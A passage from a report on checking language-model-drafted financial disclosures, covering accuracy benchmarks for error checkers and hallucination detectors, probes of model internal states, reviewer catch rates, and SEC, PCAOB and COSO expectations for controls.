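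The reviewer checks labels last, since earlier corrections may change the sentences they apply to. The reviewer checks that the company has identified every projection, plan and target as forward-looking, and that the cautionary language covers the risks that matter this quarter. If a sentence combines a forecast with a present fact, splitting it is safer. Each non-GAAP measure needs the comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation. Software can check the reconciliation's arithmetic, but a person has to check that the company excluded the same kinds of items as last quarter or can justify any change.

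A correction can introduce a new error. When Guo and colleagues' software rewrote the claims it had rejected, it added new errors to 4.1% of them. It is better to have software flag a claim and a person fix it. Each changed sentence then goes through the same checks, and before release someone compares the final text word by word with the version the team checked.

### What software can check

Fixed rules are enough for some checks. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) changed one number at a time, by between 0.5% and 20%, in the financial statements of 43 large US companies. A program with 15 accounting rules, such as that net income must be the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement, raised no false alarms and caught 52.8% of the errors. It found every mismatch between statements but only 14% of the errors in comparisons with the previous year. With 30 rules, it caught every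 error but also flagged every correct set of statements, because some of the added rules depended on line items that the data didn't include.

Panda gave fourteen language models 43 correct sets of financial statements and 62 with an error. Nine of the models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged between 95% and 100% of the correct sets as containing errors. They usually did the arithmetic correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an inconsistency with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The totals differed because the data left out Cisco's other current assets. The prompt may have encouraged these false alarms by listing simplified relationships to check, so models might do better with complete statements.

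Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 planted errors without a false alarm. But some were easy to spot, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the planted figures, the model caught 79% of the errors. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly flagged every correct set under the same prompt, so upgrading the model behind a checker can make it worse. A company can test for this by running the checker on last year's correct filings and on copies with planted, rounded errors, and repeating the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

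Guo and colleagues' FinGround is closer to a tie-out. It splits an answer into single claims and sorts them into six types: numerical, temporal, comparative, regulatory, computational, and claims about attributes of a company or other entity. For a numerical claim, it looks for a table cell with the same value, unit, period and entity. For a computational claim, such as a margin, it picks one of 47 formulas, retrieves the inputs and recalculates the result, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding. General-purpose detectors, which treat all claims alike, missed 43% of computational errors.

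On 1,200 test answers, the software caught 90.2% of the false claims, and 92.7% of its warnings were right. Its catch rate fell to 71.4% when the wrong value was within 5% of the true one. Last year's revenue of $421 million is within 5% of this year's $437 million, so a mix-up between the two years would be harder for the software to catch, but an exact comparison with the ledger would find it.

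The share of correct warnings will be much lower in a draft with few errors. Suppose 4 of 400 claims are wrong, and the software catches 90% of them but also flags 6.1% of the correct claims, the false-alarm rate in a four-week pilot with 24 analysts. It would raise about 24 false alarms alongside three or four real errors. A reviewer can check 28 warnings in an afternoon, but may stop taking them seriously after several false alarms in a row. However, the analysts in the pilot overruled the software at about the same rate every week. Half of the false alarms in Guo and colleagues' tests came from hedging words such as "approximately", which are common in earnings scripts.

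In 1,847 queries, analysts in the pilot reported 27 errors that the software had missed. About 15 were calculations whose inputs the search had failed to retrieve. The true number may be higher, because the analysts could report only the errors they noticed.

### Detectors and long documents

Many companies will be offered a simpler tool, a hallucination detector, which is usually a second language model that judges whether a source passage supports a statement. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests such detectors on four types of SEC filing: 10-Ks, 8-Ks, proxy statements and the short prospectuses of mutual funds. Each question comes with a passage of about 500 tokens and either a true answer or a deliberately false one. A language model wrote the answers, and people checked some of them. The researchers then surrounded the passage with more text from real filings, up to 30,000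 tokens, with the passage at the beginning, middle or end.

*PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a post on the accounting site Beancount.io (Thrift, 2026), lists F1 scores for the short passages. An F1 score combines the share of false answers that a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.916, probably inflated because the same model had written the test answers. Qwen3-30B scored 0.882 when it reasoned before answering and 0.848 when it didn't. A small model with 7 billion parameters was barely better than guessing. A company that runs a small model on its own machines to protect unreleased results should therefore not have that model check its own work.

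Scores fell as the text grew longer, and 30,000 tokens is short for a 10-K, which often exceeds 100,000. He and colleagues found a similar decline, from an F1 score of 40% on documents of about 2,500 words to 17% on documents of about 50,000. Document type may explain part of that decline, because their short texts were tender announcements and the long ones were company bylaws.

Errors are harder to detect in long drafts. Models make better use of information at the beginning and end of a long text than in the middle, and six of the nine models that He and colleagues tested for the effect of an error's position did worst on errors in the middle third. A long filing also contains more figures that resemble the right one, such as revenue for other years and segments, and contradictory statements can be 40 pages apart.

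Splitting the document into pieces solves only part of the problem. *Luna* (2024) tested detectors on full-length legal contracts and found that all of them became less accurate as length increased, though a version that judged short spans of text lost less accuracy. But a detector that processes one piece at a time can't detect a contradiction between page 3 and page 43. In He and colleagues' tests, the best prompt with the whole document scored slightly higher on average than the best prompt with pieces, 30.6% against 28.9%. A spreadsheet of claims avoids the choice between the whole document and pieces, because the detector can check each claim against one short source and ordinary software can compare all the rows that concern the same measure and period.

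PHANTOM's single score also doesn't show which errors a detector misses. About 81% of the false answers in PHANTOM misrepresent the source, and fewer than 1% contradict it outright. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) used PHANTOM's filings to produce nine kinds of false answer and recorded how many of each kind a detector missed. The last column of the table below is a judgement about which part of a tie-out covers the same error.

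| Kind of false answer | Missed by the detector | Covered in a tie-out by |
|---|---|---|
| False regulatory requirement | 5.3% | A lawyer's reading |
| Wrong number | 6.8% | Match with the ledger |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% | Check of period, unit and sign |
| Wrong entity | 17.6% | Labels on the source record |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% | The responsible manager |
| Error of reasoning | 38.2% | Recalculation or the responsible manager |

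The detector was good at finding wrong numbers, which a check against the ledger would catch anyway. It missed about a quarter of unsupported inferences, a category that includes "driven by higher volumes in Europe." Surprisingly, it was better at catching small changes than answers that were far from the truth, so a reviewer should not assume that a detector will catch the worst mistakes.

The study's revised prompt raised the detector's accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%, but that result is less impressive than it looks. Of the 4,085 answers, 3,654 were false, so a detector that called every answer false would have scored 89%. The revised prompt also included the correct answer. A company checking a draft would have that only if someone had already looked up the right figure, and it could then compare the draft with that figure directly.

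Chen and colleagues also found that the original detector missed between 19% and 24% of false answers regardless of text length, which conflicts with PHANTOM's results. Neither study explains the difference. PHANTOM's scores are also less reliable because its false answers average 76.5 words and its true ones 35.0. A detector could do fairly well by flagging long answers as false, but false sentences in an MD&A are not usually longer than true ones.

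### Reading the model's internal states

Another approach is to examine the internal states of the model that wrote the text. These are lists of numbers the model computes as it produces each token, and they can carry information about whether the answer is right. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, recorded these states at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged them over each answer and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on answers already known to be right or wrong. The probe then scores how likely each new answer is to be correct.

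Wang tested three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on numerical questions about company filings. The most worrying errors were those where a model gave the same wrong answer eight times when asked repeatedly. On the larger test, 19% of Qwen3-8B's answers were errors of this kind, which rerunning the prompt would not have exposed.

The usual measure for such a method is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Among the answers that never changed, probes scored 0.68 to 0.77, and the best signal from the model's output, such as the probability it assigned to its own words, scored 0.55 to 0.63. But a probe on an untrained network scored 0.63 in a pilot, because the wording of the question and answer alone gives some clues. The gain from the model's knowledge is therefore modest.

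Probes are most useful for deciding what to read first. On Qwen3-8B, a reviewer who read the 20% of answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious would catch 45% of the errors. Reading the same number of answers would catch 37% if they were ranked by asking the model whether each answer was true, and 20% if they were picked at random. If the probe's rate held for a draft with 400 claims and four errors, reading 80 claims would find about two of the four errors.

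The probe had the largest advantage over other signals on sign errors and on calculations that used the right inputs but the wrong operation. Its advantage was smaller when the model chose the wrong row or period, and it had no consistent advantage on scale errors, which Nandula found most often in small models. Wang's test counted most answers that were wrong by a factor of 100 or 1,000 as correct, to allow for differences in how filings present figures, so "$3.2 billion" for "$3.2 million" could have passed.

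A company can read a model's internal states only if it runs the model itself, which rules out the usual commercial services. A probe trained on one set of questions lost much of its accuracy on the other set, so the company would need several thousand graded examples from its own work. Wang tested only numerical answers, so the results don't cover invented causes.

### Reviewers who trust fluent text

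People miss many errors when they check a draft only by reading it. He et al. gave 100 of their documents to two second-year finance students, who knew that the documents contained errors. The students found 61% of the simple errors, such as impossible dates, 45% of those that required financial knowledge, and 44% of those that required reasoning, such as a growth rate in the text that conflicts with a table. About 84% of the errors they reported were real. Experienced controllers would probably do better, especially with the ledger open, but they would also be checking a real draft near a deadline. He et al. cite a 2024 Gartner survey in which a third of finance staff said they made several errors a week.

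Errors are harder to catch in polished text. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, 2026) describes invented citations in papers that passed expert peer review at leading conferences, though a quick search would have exposed each one. Reviewers aren't usually expected to look up every reference, so the finding mainly shows that people tend not to check routine details that look right. A reviewer could miss a wrong dollar amount in the middle of an MD&A for the same reason.

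The same failure has occurred in court filings. The research site AIMultiple cites a public database that listed 1,598 cases involving AI hallucinations by 9 June 2026 and was growing by about eight a day. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado fined two lawyers $3,000 each after finding roughly 30 defective citations in their filings. Some of the people in these cases never read the text closely, so the database is better evidence that people skip checks than that careful checks miss errors.

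No published study appears to have given finance staff a model-written MD&A with known errors and counted how many they missed. In the basketball-report experiment mentioned earlier, links to the sources made readers faster but no better at finding errors. ON Semiconductor would need to run its own test to know whether its manager is right to edit the AI drafts less and less.

Reviewers can approve a fluently written draft without checking its claims. One way to counter this is to have them enter the source and its figure for each claim, rather than just approve the draft. It also helps to hide the draft's figure until the reviewer has looked up the record, because people who expect to see $142 million can read $124 million as a match.

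### How many errors get through

Suppose a set of draft documents contains 400 claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, roughly the rate at which filings contradicted the investment memos discussed earlier. The set would contain four errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it contains none is 0.99<sup>400</sup>, or 1.8%.

Now add two checks. The first catches a share c<sub>1</sub> of the errors, and the second catches a share c<sub>2</sub> of those that the first missed. With N claims and an error rate p, the expected number of errors left is

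N × p × (1 − c<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − c<sub>2</sub>)

and the chance that none is left is

[1 − p × (1 − c<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − c<sub>2</sub>)]<sup>N</sup>

| Checks | Errors left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.8% |
| One that catches 90% | 0.4 | 67% |
| The same, then a second that catches 90% of the rest | 0.04 | 96% |
| The same, then a second that catches half of the rest | 0.2 | 82% |

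The calculation assumes that both checks cover every claim and that corrections add no new errors. It counts every error, although most would not be material. Real errors also tend to cluster in certain drafts, as they did in the memos. More drafts would therefore be clean than the table suggests, and the bad ones would be worse. The 90% catch rate is optimistic for a person who only reads the draft. If a reader caught half of the errors, about the share the students caught, two would remain on average and the chance of a clean draft would be 13%.

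The difference between 96% and 82% comes entirely from c<sub>2</sub>. A second reviewer may catch 90% of the errors in a fresh draft but far fewer of those that survived the first review, because people working from the same documents tend to miss the same errors. Suppose one error in ten is an invented cause that agrees with last quarter's text and everything else in the folder. Even if the first reviewer catches all the other errors, additional reviewers with the same folder will find nothing more, and the draft will still have an average of 0.4 errors and a 67% chance of being clean. The company could find the remaining errors by calling someone who knows the actual causes, such as the sales manager in Frankfurt.

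Even if each extra reviewer caught half of the remaining errors, three of them would raise the chance of a clean draft to only 95%, slightly less than one independent check that catches 90% of errors. A new source of evidence is therefore worth more than another reviewer. Comparing the draft with the ledger, talking to the manager and listing events from the board papers can each find errors that the other two can't. Reviewers who see earlier reviewers' tick marks are even less independent, since they may assume that someone has already done the work.

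A second copy of the drafting model is a weak check because it may repeat the error, as Wang's eight repeated answers show. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Seven models that Panda tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and MiniMax, gave identical verdicts on all 105 sets of statements, so running all seven would have added nothing to running one. A fixed rule or an exact match with the ledger is a more independent check than another language model.

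A company can measure its catch rates by planting 20 errors in a copy of an old draft and counting how many the reviewers find. It can also have two people check the same draft separately and compare their lists. If the first finds six errors and the second finds five, with three on both lists, the second person found half of the errors on the first person's list. If the second person also found about half of all the errors, the draft had about ten. Together the two found eight, so about two remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it is too low if both people tend to notice the same errors. If all five errors the second person found had also been on the first person's list, the estimate would have been six errors in total, with none remaining.

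## What regulators, auditors and control frameworks expect

No SEC rule specifically covers how a company may use a language model to write its reports. The most important rules, from 2002 and 2003, require a company to have working controls over what it publishes, whatever tools its staff use.

### Two sets of controls

Rule 13a-15 under the Exchange Act requires public companies to maintain disclosure controls and internal control over financial reporting. Disclosure controls cover everything a company must disclose in the reports it files with or submits to the SEC. They should ensure that staff record, process, summarise and report this information on time, and that it reaches senior officers early enough for them to decide what to disclose. Internal control over financial reporting should give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable and follow accounting rules,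 so it includes accurate records of transactions, approval of spending and protection against theft.

Disclosure controls apply to a machine-written MD&A paragraph. Internal control over financial reporting covers the ledger figures the paragraph quotes, but not its wording or its explanation of why a figure changed. In the cash-flow example, the ledger and the cash flow statement both had the right figure, $124 million, so internal control over financial reporting may have worked. The disclosure controls failed because nobody noticed that MD&A and the release gave $142 million.

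| What the model does | Controls that cover it |
|---|---|
| Drafts an explanation in MD&A or a risk factor | Disclosure controls |
| Drafts a note to the financial statements | Both |
| Matches bank records to the ledger or proposes an accounting entry | Both, since the result goes into the statements |
| Drafts an earnings release that the company furnishes on an 8-K | Disclosure controls |
| Drafts a call script that the company never gives to the SEC | Neither, though the disclosure committee can still review it |

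Management must evaluate its disclosure controls every quarter and publish its conclusion in the 10-Q or 10-K, but the rule doesn't prescribe a method. Management must also evaluate internal control over financial reporting every year, using a recognised framework. It can't call that control effective if there is a material weakness, which means a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a material misstatement in its financial statements in time. At larger companies the auditor also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, but no outside accountant gives one on disclosure controls. This means that ON Semiconductor and companies like it use AI most in the passages whose controls get the least outside scrutiny.

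A company can break Rule 13a-15 without publishing anything false. In 2021 the SEC charged First American, a title insurer, after a journalist found that its website had exposed customers' documents. The executives responsible for the company's public statement about the exposure didn't know that security staff had found the flaw months earlier and had not fixed it. First American paid about $488,000, and the SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to mislead. The same problem arises when nobody asks the sales manager in Frankfurt, who knows why revenue rose. The company would probably escape liability under Rule 10b-5 because the manager had no connection to the text, but the SEC would object to that lack of connection under Rule 13a-15. Only the SEC can enforce that rule, since courts don't let investors sue for a breach of it.

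The SEC has also applied the rule to figures in earnings releases. In 2023 the technology services company DXC paid $8 million to settle charges that it had inflated its non-GAAP profit by labelling ordinary expenses as one-off merger costs. The SEC found that DXC lacked adequate disclosure controls for such measures. A company would be in a similar position if it let a model propose which costs to exclude and had no written policy for checking the proposals.

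One mistake doesn't prove that the controls are defective, however. In the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds, a New York federal judge dismissed the disclosure-controls claim in 2024. SolarWinds had a system for reporting security incidents to executives, but staff had misjudged how serious some incidents were. The judge held that errors can happen in a sound system. By the same reasoning, a company that misses one wrong sentence in a machine-written draft has a good defense against a controls claim, as long as it has a procedure for checking those drafts and follows it.

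### How the SEC staff's position developed

The SEC's chief accountant is the commission's principal adviser on accounting and auditing, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025). Remarks about AI by staff in the Office of the Chief Accountant have become more specific since mid-2025, but they have added no new legal duty.

On 3 June 2025 Anita Doutt, then acting deputy chief accountant, told a legal conference that risk assessments and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps would be essential safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) reports that the SEC was monitoring both companies and their auditors. Retracing the steps of a language model is difficult. A company can save the prompt, sources and output to show what the model had to work with, but nobody can tell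 from the model's weights why it chose "higher volumes in Europe" over another reason. For a drafting tool, the practical substitute is to trace each claim to a record outside the model.

The risk-assessment part was familiar from 2023, when Paul Munter, then chief accountant, criticised managers and auditors who looked only at risks that directly affect financial reporting and ignored wider problems in the business (*The Importance of a Comprehensive Risk Assessment by Auditors and Management*, 2023). A narrow assessment would miss, for example, a chatbot that the sales department uses to summarise contracts, although its summaries could end up in an MD&A. At the end of 2025 the staff were still gathering information. Moss Adams' *Q4 2025 SEC Regulatory and Reporting Updates* (2026) describes AI as a central theme of a conference where members of the office said they wanted to understand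 how companies used it and how it affected internal control.

*SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) details three concerns that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant, set out on 4 June 2026.

Dusza started with vendors, whose services may contain AI that the customer doesn't know about. "Does management even have the right handle on what these systems are?" he asked. A company could acquire AI drafting through an update to its reporting software without ever deciding to use it. He also asked what assurance companies get from these providers. The SOC 2 report that lawyers recommend for drafting tools usually covers security and confidentiality, so it can help show that unreleased results are safe but not that the draft is accurate. For systems that feed the financial statements, accountants normally want a SOC 1 report, in which an auditor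 examines the vendor's controls that matter to its customers' accounts, but even that would test the vendor's procedures and not the particular draft.

His next concern was data. Auditors have long tested whether data are reliable, but AI uses far more data, both in training and in operation. A company can't inspect the text a commercial model was trained on, but it can control what the model receives for a particular draft. That control should prevent failures like the one at the invented company, whose folder contained the superseded analysis of 9 October.

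The third concern was whether management keeps up with the changes its staff make. Traditionally, only a small group of authorised people could change the systems behind financial reporting. Companies now encourage employees at every level to build things with AI, so an analyst can alter how the company writes its MD&A by editing a prompt. Dusza asked how often companies update their risk assessments, and whether they do so in enough detail and throughout the year. A company that reviews its risks only each January would not notice that edit until the following year.

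He said the staff might issue something more formal within months, most likely a set of reminders and questions. On 3 December 2026 the chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published them as *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*.

### "Super intelligence"

In the SEC's recent documents, "super intelligence" or "SI" means ordinary artificial intelligence, including the language models covered in this report, whereas AI researchers usually use the term for a system that outperforms people at everything. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use the new term in official correspondence and public communications, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump Says SEC Will Make 'Super Intelligence' Mandatory in Place of 'AI'*. The SEC then scheduled a roundtable for 9 November on super intelligence and machine-readable data (Alois (2026), in *SEC And AI*).

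President Trump wrote on 28 November that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory for public companies. The SEC had issued no such rule by then, and Faisal expects that a binding rule would require a long rulemaking process and face court challenges. Until a rule exists, companies can keep writing "artificial intelligence". A company that adopts the new term should define it, because an investor could otherwise read "our super intelligence tools" as an exaggerated claim about the product.

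### What the chief accountant said in December 2026

In his statement, Hohl says management remains responsible for accurate financial statements and effective internal control and can't pass that responsibility to a technology supplier, according to 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), a Chinese business news report. He accepts that the technology can speed up analysis and help find unusual transactions, but says it can also lead to error or fraud because it is opaque, probabilistic, adaptive and able to act on its own.

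Companies should govern the tools through their existing internal control frameworks. 新浪财经's *美国SEC警示财报中的人工智能风险并设定合规护栏* (2026), another Chinese account, reports his view that a person must always be responsible for the numbers and that over-reliance on AI tools is a failure of human accountability. The principles of accountability, governance, effective controls and professional judgement still apply.

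In the most practical passage, the staff say that a company should strengthen human review if it has not fully validated a system's reliability. The company may gradually reduce real-time checking of each output, but it may not remove human oversight, and management stays responsible for the system's design, deployment, output and monitoring. The staff therefore expect evidence that a system is reliable before a company reduces its checking.

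According to both accounts, Hohl was addressing financial statements and the controls over them. MD&A is outside the financial statements, but a company would find it hard to justify applying a looser standard to a machine-written MD&A paragraph when that text can lead to liability without fault in a share offering.

The accounts of the statement give no figure for sufficient validation. A rough one is easy to calculate. Suppose a company has checked n claims from its drafting tool and found no errors. If the errors are independent, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below p when

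(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show that the error rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 claims without an error. To show that it is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. The hypothetical drafts contain 400 claims per quarter, so the company would need one error-free quarter to meet the first target and eight to meet the second.

The first target is of little use, because a 1% error rate left four errors in the unchecked drafts. Even at 0.1%, the chance of a draft with no errors is only 67%. So two years without an error wouldn't justify publishing the text unread, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Each replacement weakens the earlier evidence, since a newer version can do worse than the old one, as happened when Panda tested two generations of Claude as error checkers.

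A company could gather evidence faster by running the tool on past quarters, for which it already knows the right answers. The test is fairer if it uses internal records that the company never published, because the model may have seen the company's public filings in training and could reproduce them from memory.

Validation works better for copied figures than for explanations of results. If software fills a template with figures from the ledger, staff can test the link for each field and then check samples, with a full check whenever something changes. But nobody can test in advance whether a model will find the true reason for next quarter's growth, so a manager still has to confirm the reason every time. Hohl's principle would then allow a company to check copied figures less closely and use the time saved to ask more questions about causes.

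### The COSO framework and one paragraph

Most American companies use the control framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body supported by five accounting and finance associations. Its 2013 framework has seventeen principles grouped under five components. The SEC accepts it for the annual evaluation of internal control over financial reporting. It also covers other kinds of reporting, so a company can use it for disclosure controls.

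In February 2026 COSO issued guidance on applying the framework to generative AI. It sorts uses by what the tool does in a process, such as extracting data, reconciling transactions, forecasting or summarising documents. A drafting tool can belong to several types, since it searches a folder, calculates a percentage and writes a sentence. Sorting by use is more helpful than listing approved products, because a chatbot that is harmless when it suggests questions for a rehearsal is risky when it explains a change in revenue. The guidance's steps, which follow the framework, are to set up governance, list the uses, assess their risks, design controls and monitor the results.

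The controls in the table are one way to apply the five components to the revenue paragraph from the invented 10-Q.

| Component | Control over the revenue paragraph | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | The financial reporting manager owns the paragraph and knows how the tool fails | A written policy that names the owner |
| Risk assessment | The team lists what could go wrong: an invented cause, an old file, a prompt that asks for an upbeat tone, a new model version | The list, with a date after the latest change to the tool |
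| Control activities | The model sees only approved sources, software fills the figures, and someone else ties out each claim | The spreadsheet of claims |
| Information and communication | The regional manager sends the reason for the change before drafting starts, and an open question goes to the disclosure committee | The manager's note and the committee's minutes |
| Monitoring | Staff record the errors that reviewers find, plant test errors, and retest when the vendor changes the model | Error rates for each quarter |

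The last column matters as much as the middle one, because "the controller reviews the draft" describes only what is supposed to happen. An evaluator needs to know what the controller compared the draft with, how large a difference led to a question, and what happened next. Auditors ask the same things about any management review control. Without a record of the review, it is hard to tell whether anyone performed it.

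Two of the risks in the table are easy to overlook. The framework asks companies to consider fraud, and someone under pressure could misuse a drafting tool by removing an unwelcome memo from its source folder. The draft would then be consistent with every source the model had. The framework also asks companies to identify changes that could affect their controls. For ordinary software, that means new releases that the IT department installs, but for a hosted language model it also includes changes the vendor makes, which the customer may learn about only from the output.

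Crowe's *AI for ICFR*, advice from an accounting firm, turns the framework into a work plan. It advises companies to keep a current inventory of their AI tools, including those bought only to save time, record the reason for each tool's risk rating, and link each tool to the person who owns the related control. Crowe suggests rating each use by its effect on the financial statements, the judgement it requires, its degree of automation and the reliability of its input and output data. The first criterion would give MD&A drafting a low score, because the text doesn't change the financial statements. A company that adopts the scale should add a criterion for legal exposure, or it will apply its weakest controls to the text that is hardest to check.

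### What auditors read and what they test

Auditors of American public companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). One of these, AS 2710, gives them a limited duty to read the rest of an annual report for conflicts with the audited statements.

If MD&A conflicts with the statements and the statements are right, the auditor asks the company to correct MD&A. If the company refuses, the auditor tells the audit committee and considers whether to add a paragraph about the conflict to the audit report, withhold the report or resign. Few companies would refuse to correct a wrong cash-flow figure. The auditor has a similar duty to read MD&A when reviewing a 10-Q and should have questioned the $142 million there too, but the duty doesn't cover the earnings release.

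AS 2710's second procedure covers statements that don't conflict with the accounts but that the auditor believes are false. For example, an auditor who tested European prices during the revenue audit might know that "higher volumes in Europe" is wrong. The auditor must then discuss the statement with the company and, if concerns remain, consider steps such as notifying the company in writing and consulting a lawyer. This helps only when the auditor happens to know the truth, because auditors aren't required to investigate whether such statements are true.

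British auditors have to say more in public. Under the Companies Act 2006, they must state whether the strategic report, the main narrative section of a UK annual report, is consistent with the accounts. They must also state whether they have identified material misstatements in it, given what they learned during the audit. They don't have to verify each sentence.

The auditor's tests of controls also don't cover the drafting tool in most cases. An audit of internal control over financial reporting examines how the company produces its financial statements, so it would normally exclude a tool that writes only MD&A but include one that drafts the notes or matches transactions. For tools that are included, one provision of AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard on internal control, is hard to apply. It lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the program hasn't changed and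 the general controls over IT are sound, because a program that worked last year will do the same thing this year. A language model may give a different answer to the same question, and its vendor may have changed it, so an auditor would need some other reason to rely on last year's result.

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued a practice aid with one part on companies' use of AI and another on auditors' own use (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Under the aid, auditors should find out early in an engagement how far the company relies on AI in its reporting, whether directly in accounting or indirectly through other parts of the business. Indirect uses would include a sales team's forecasting tool whose output supports an estimate in the accounts. Auditors should also separate AI from ordinary automation,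 since the difference may change their assessment of the risks. The AICPA also warns that AI can distort audit evidence and auditors' judgement unless firms strengthen controls, supervision and scepticism.

Audits of public companies follow the PCAOB's standards, not the AICPA's. The AICPA's practice aid is not an auditing standard, but it is useful advice for those audits from the profession's main body.

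The PCAOB has not adopted a standard on language models either. Its closest rules are amendments on analysing electronic data, which apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. They cover, among other things, whether the electronic information a company supplies is reliable, and they apply whatever software the auditor uses. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reports that the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job. In PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech about the board's advisory group, the speaker asked how auditors can preserve due care, scepticism, independence and accountability when tools start to influence judgements that people used to make.

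Independence rules prohibit an auditor from designing or running systems that generate significant information for a client's financial statements, because it would then be auditing its own work. An audit firm could break that rule by licensing an AI tool to a client for drafting the notes. The problem would be less clear-cut if the tool drafted only MD&A. EY (2026) lists auditor independence among the themes that regulators stressed at a recent conference, as AI and new types of ownership change the profession.

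If the audit team also uses a language model to summarise the MD&A, that model could fail to flag an unsupported explanation that the drafting model introduced. The auditor adds value here by checking the explanation against evidence gathered elsewhere, such as the price lists.

### Principles, bans and tests

Dusza said the staff had not written detailed rules because the tools vary widely, range from simple to highly autonomous, and change so fast that the right approach is hard to define in a prescriptive or definitive document. The tests of drafting methods partly support him. A rule written in 2024 might have told companies to choose a model with a low hallucination rate, but the larger gains seem to come from using templates, keeping source folders clean and calling the person who knows the answer.

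With only principles to follow, though, a company that wants to do the right thing can't tell from Hohl's statement, as the accounts describe it, whether it can check less after 300 error-free claims or only after 3,000. Another company could save money by deciding that its tool is reliable and recording this as a judgement, and the SEC would find out only after something had gone wrong.

The UK reporting consultancy Falcon Windsor at first tried to persuade regulators to temporarily ban chatbots from corporate reporting, fearing they would damage the trust that reports are meant to build. Within months it instead launched guidance on using them responsibly, as its *If you can’t change your mind about AI…* recounts. Its later work with the software company Insig AI, *Your precocious intern* (2025), advises companies to treat the model like a clever but inexperienced junior. The advice covers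 any narrative statement investors rely on, including results statements and trading updates, so it is broader than the US definition of disclosure controls. A ban would have been hard to enforce, because detectors can't reliably prove that an edited paragraph came from a model.

In a 2025 article on narrative reporting, Chiu proposes that supervisors in the UK and EU test the AI systems that companies use for reporting. The proposal makes more sense there than it would in the United States, where Section 11 gives companies a strong reason to test their own tools by making them liable for misstatements even if they were careful. UK companies have less reason to do so because Section 90A protects them from liability for merely careless mistakes, so testing by supervisors is worth more. The EU's AI Act imposes testing duties on high-risk uses, but its list of those uses doesn't include drafting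 company reports.

A supervisor could also spot the same error recurring across companies, which no single company can see. If hundreds of companies use the same few models, one weakness could put the same kind of error into hundreds of reports in the same week. The identical verdicts in Panda's experiment make such shared weaknesses plausible.

The main difficulty in certifying a model is deciding what to test. A model's error rate depends on the prompt, the template, the documents in the folder and the people who check the result. In the invented example, the same model writes a false paragraph from last quarter's text and a true one from the final analysis. A certificate for the model would cover neither case, and a supervisor can't inspect every company's folder each quarter. A certificate could even do harm if it led staff to read less carefully. It would also go out of date with the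 model's next version.

As a cheaper alternative, supervisors could publish a standard set of unreleased or synthetic company records with known answers, and companies could run their own drafting process on it, including the steps people do. This would test the whole process and provide a common measure for Hohl's idea of validation. Keeping the answers out of training data would take work, and companies could still prepare for the test. No regulator appears to have proposed this.

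Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards are expected to declare whether their material controls, including controls over reporting, were effective for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. Companies may depart from the code if they explain why. The first declarations will appear in 2027 and could show whether boards think AI drafting needs a material control.

### What is binding and what companies do

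| Source | Status | Effect on machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 13a-15 | Binding on companies; the SEC enforces it | Requires controls over MD&A, releases submitted to the SEC and financial statements |
| PCAOB standards | Binding on auditors of US public companies | Require a reading of MD&A for conflicts, and tests of controls over the statements at larger companies |
| COSO's 2013 framework | The usual way to meet the requirement for a recognised framework | Covers tools that affect the financial statements; optional for disclosure controls |
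| COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI | Advice | Helps a company apply the framework |
| Hohl's statement | The views of SEC staff, without the force of a rule | Shows what the staff are likely to ask |
| AICPA practice aid | Advice | Shows what auditors may ask |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | Comply or explain | Asks boards for a declaration on controls, including reporting |

A company that ignores this advice has broken no rule, but the SEC could cite Hohl's statement to show that the company knew what SEC staff expected. The statement would be useful evidence in a negligence case, especially against a company that had reduced its checks without any record of validating the tool.

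Little is known about how well companies comply. KPMG (2026) found in July that companies had mostly kept AI out of preparing the core financial statements, processing accounting entries and reporting, because they worried about governance and whether auditors could follow what the AI had done. Most finance leaders regarded AI that supports a human decision as manageable. But companies also had an incomplete view of where their staff used AI, the weakness Dusza described, so they can't be sure they have kept it out of their reports. The answers to one of KPMG's questions were 10%, 25% and 65%, which would fit a group of only 20 people, so the results may not represent companies in general.

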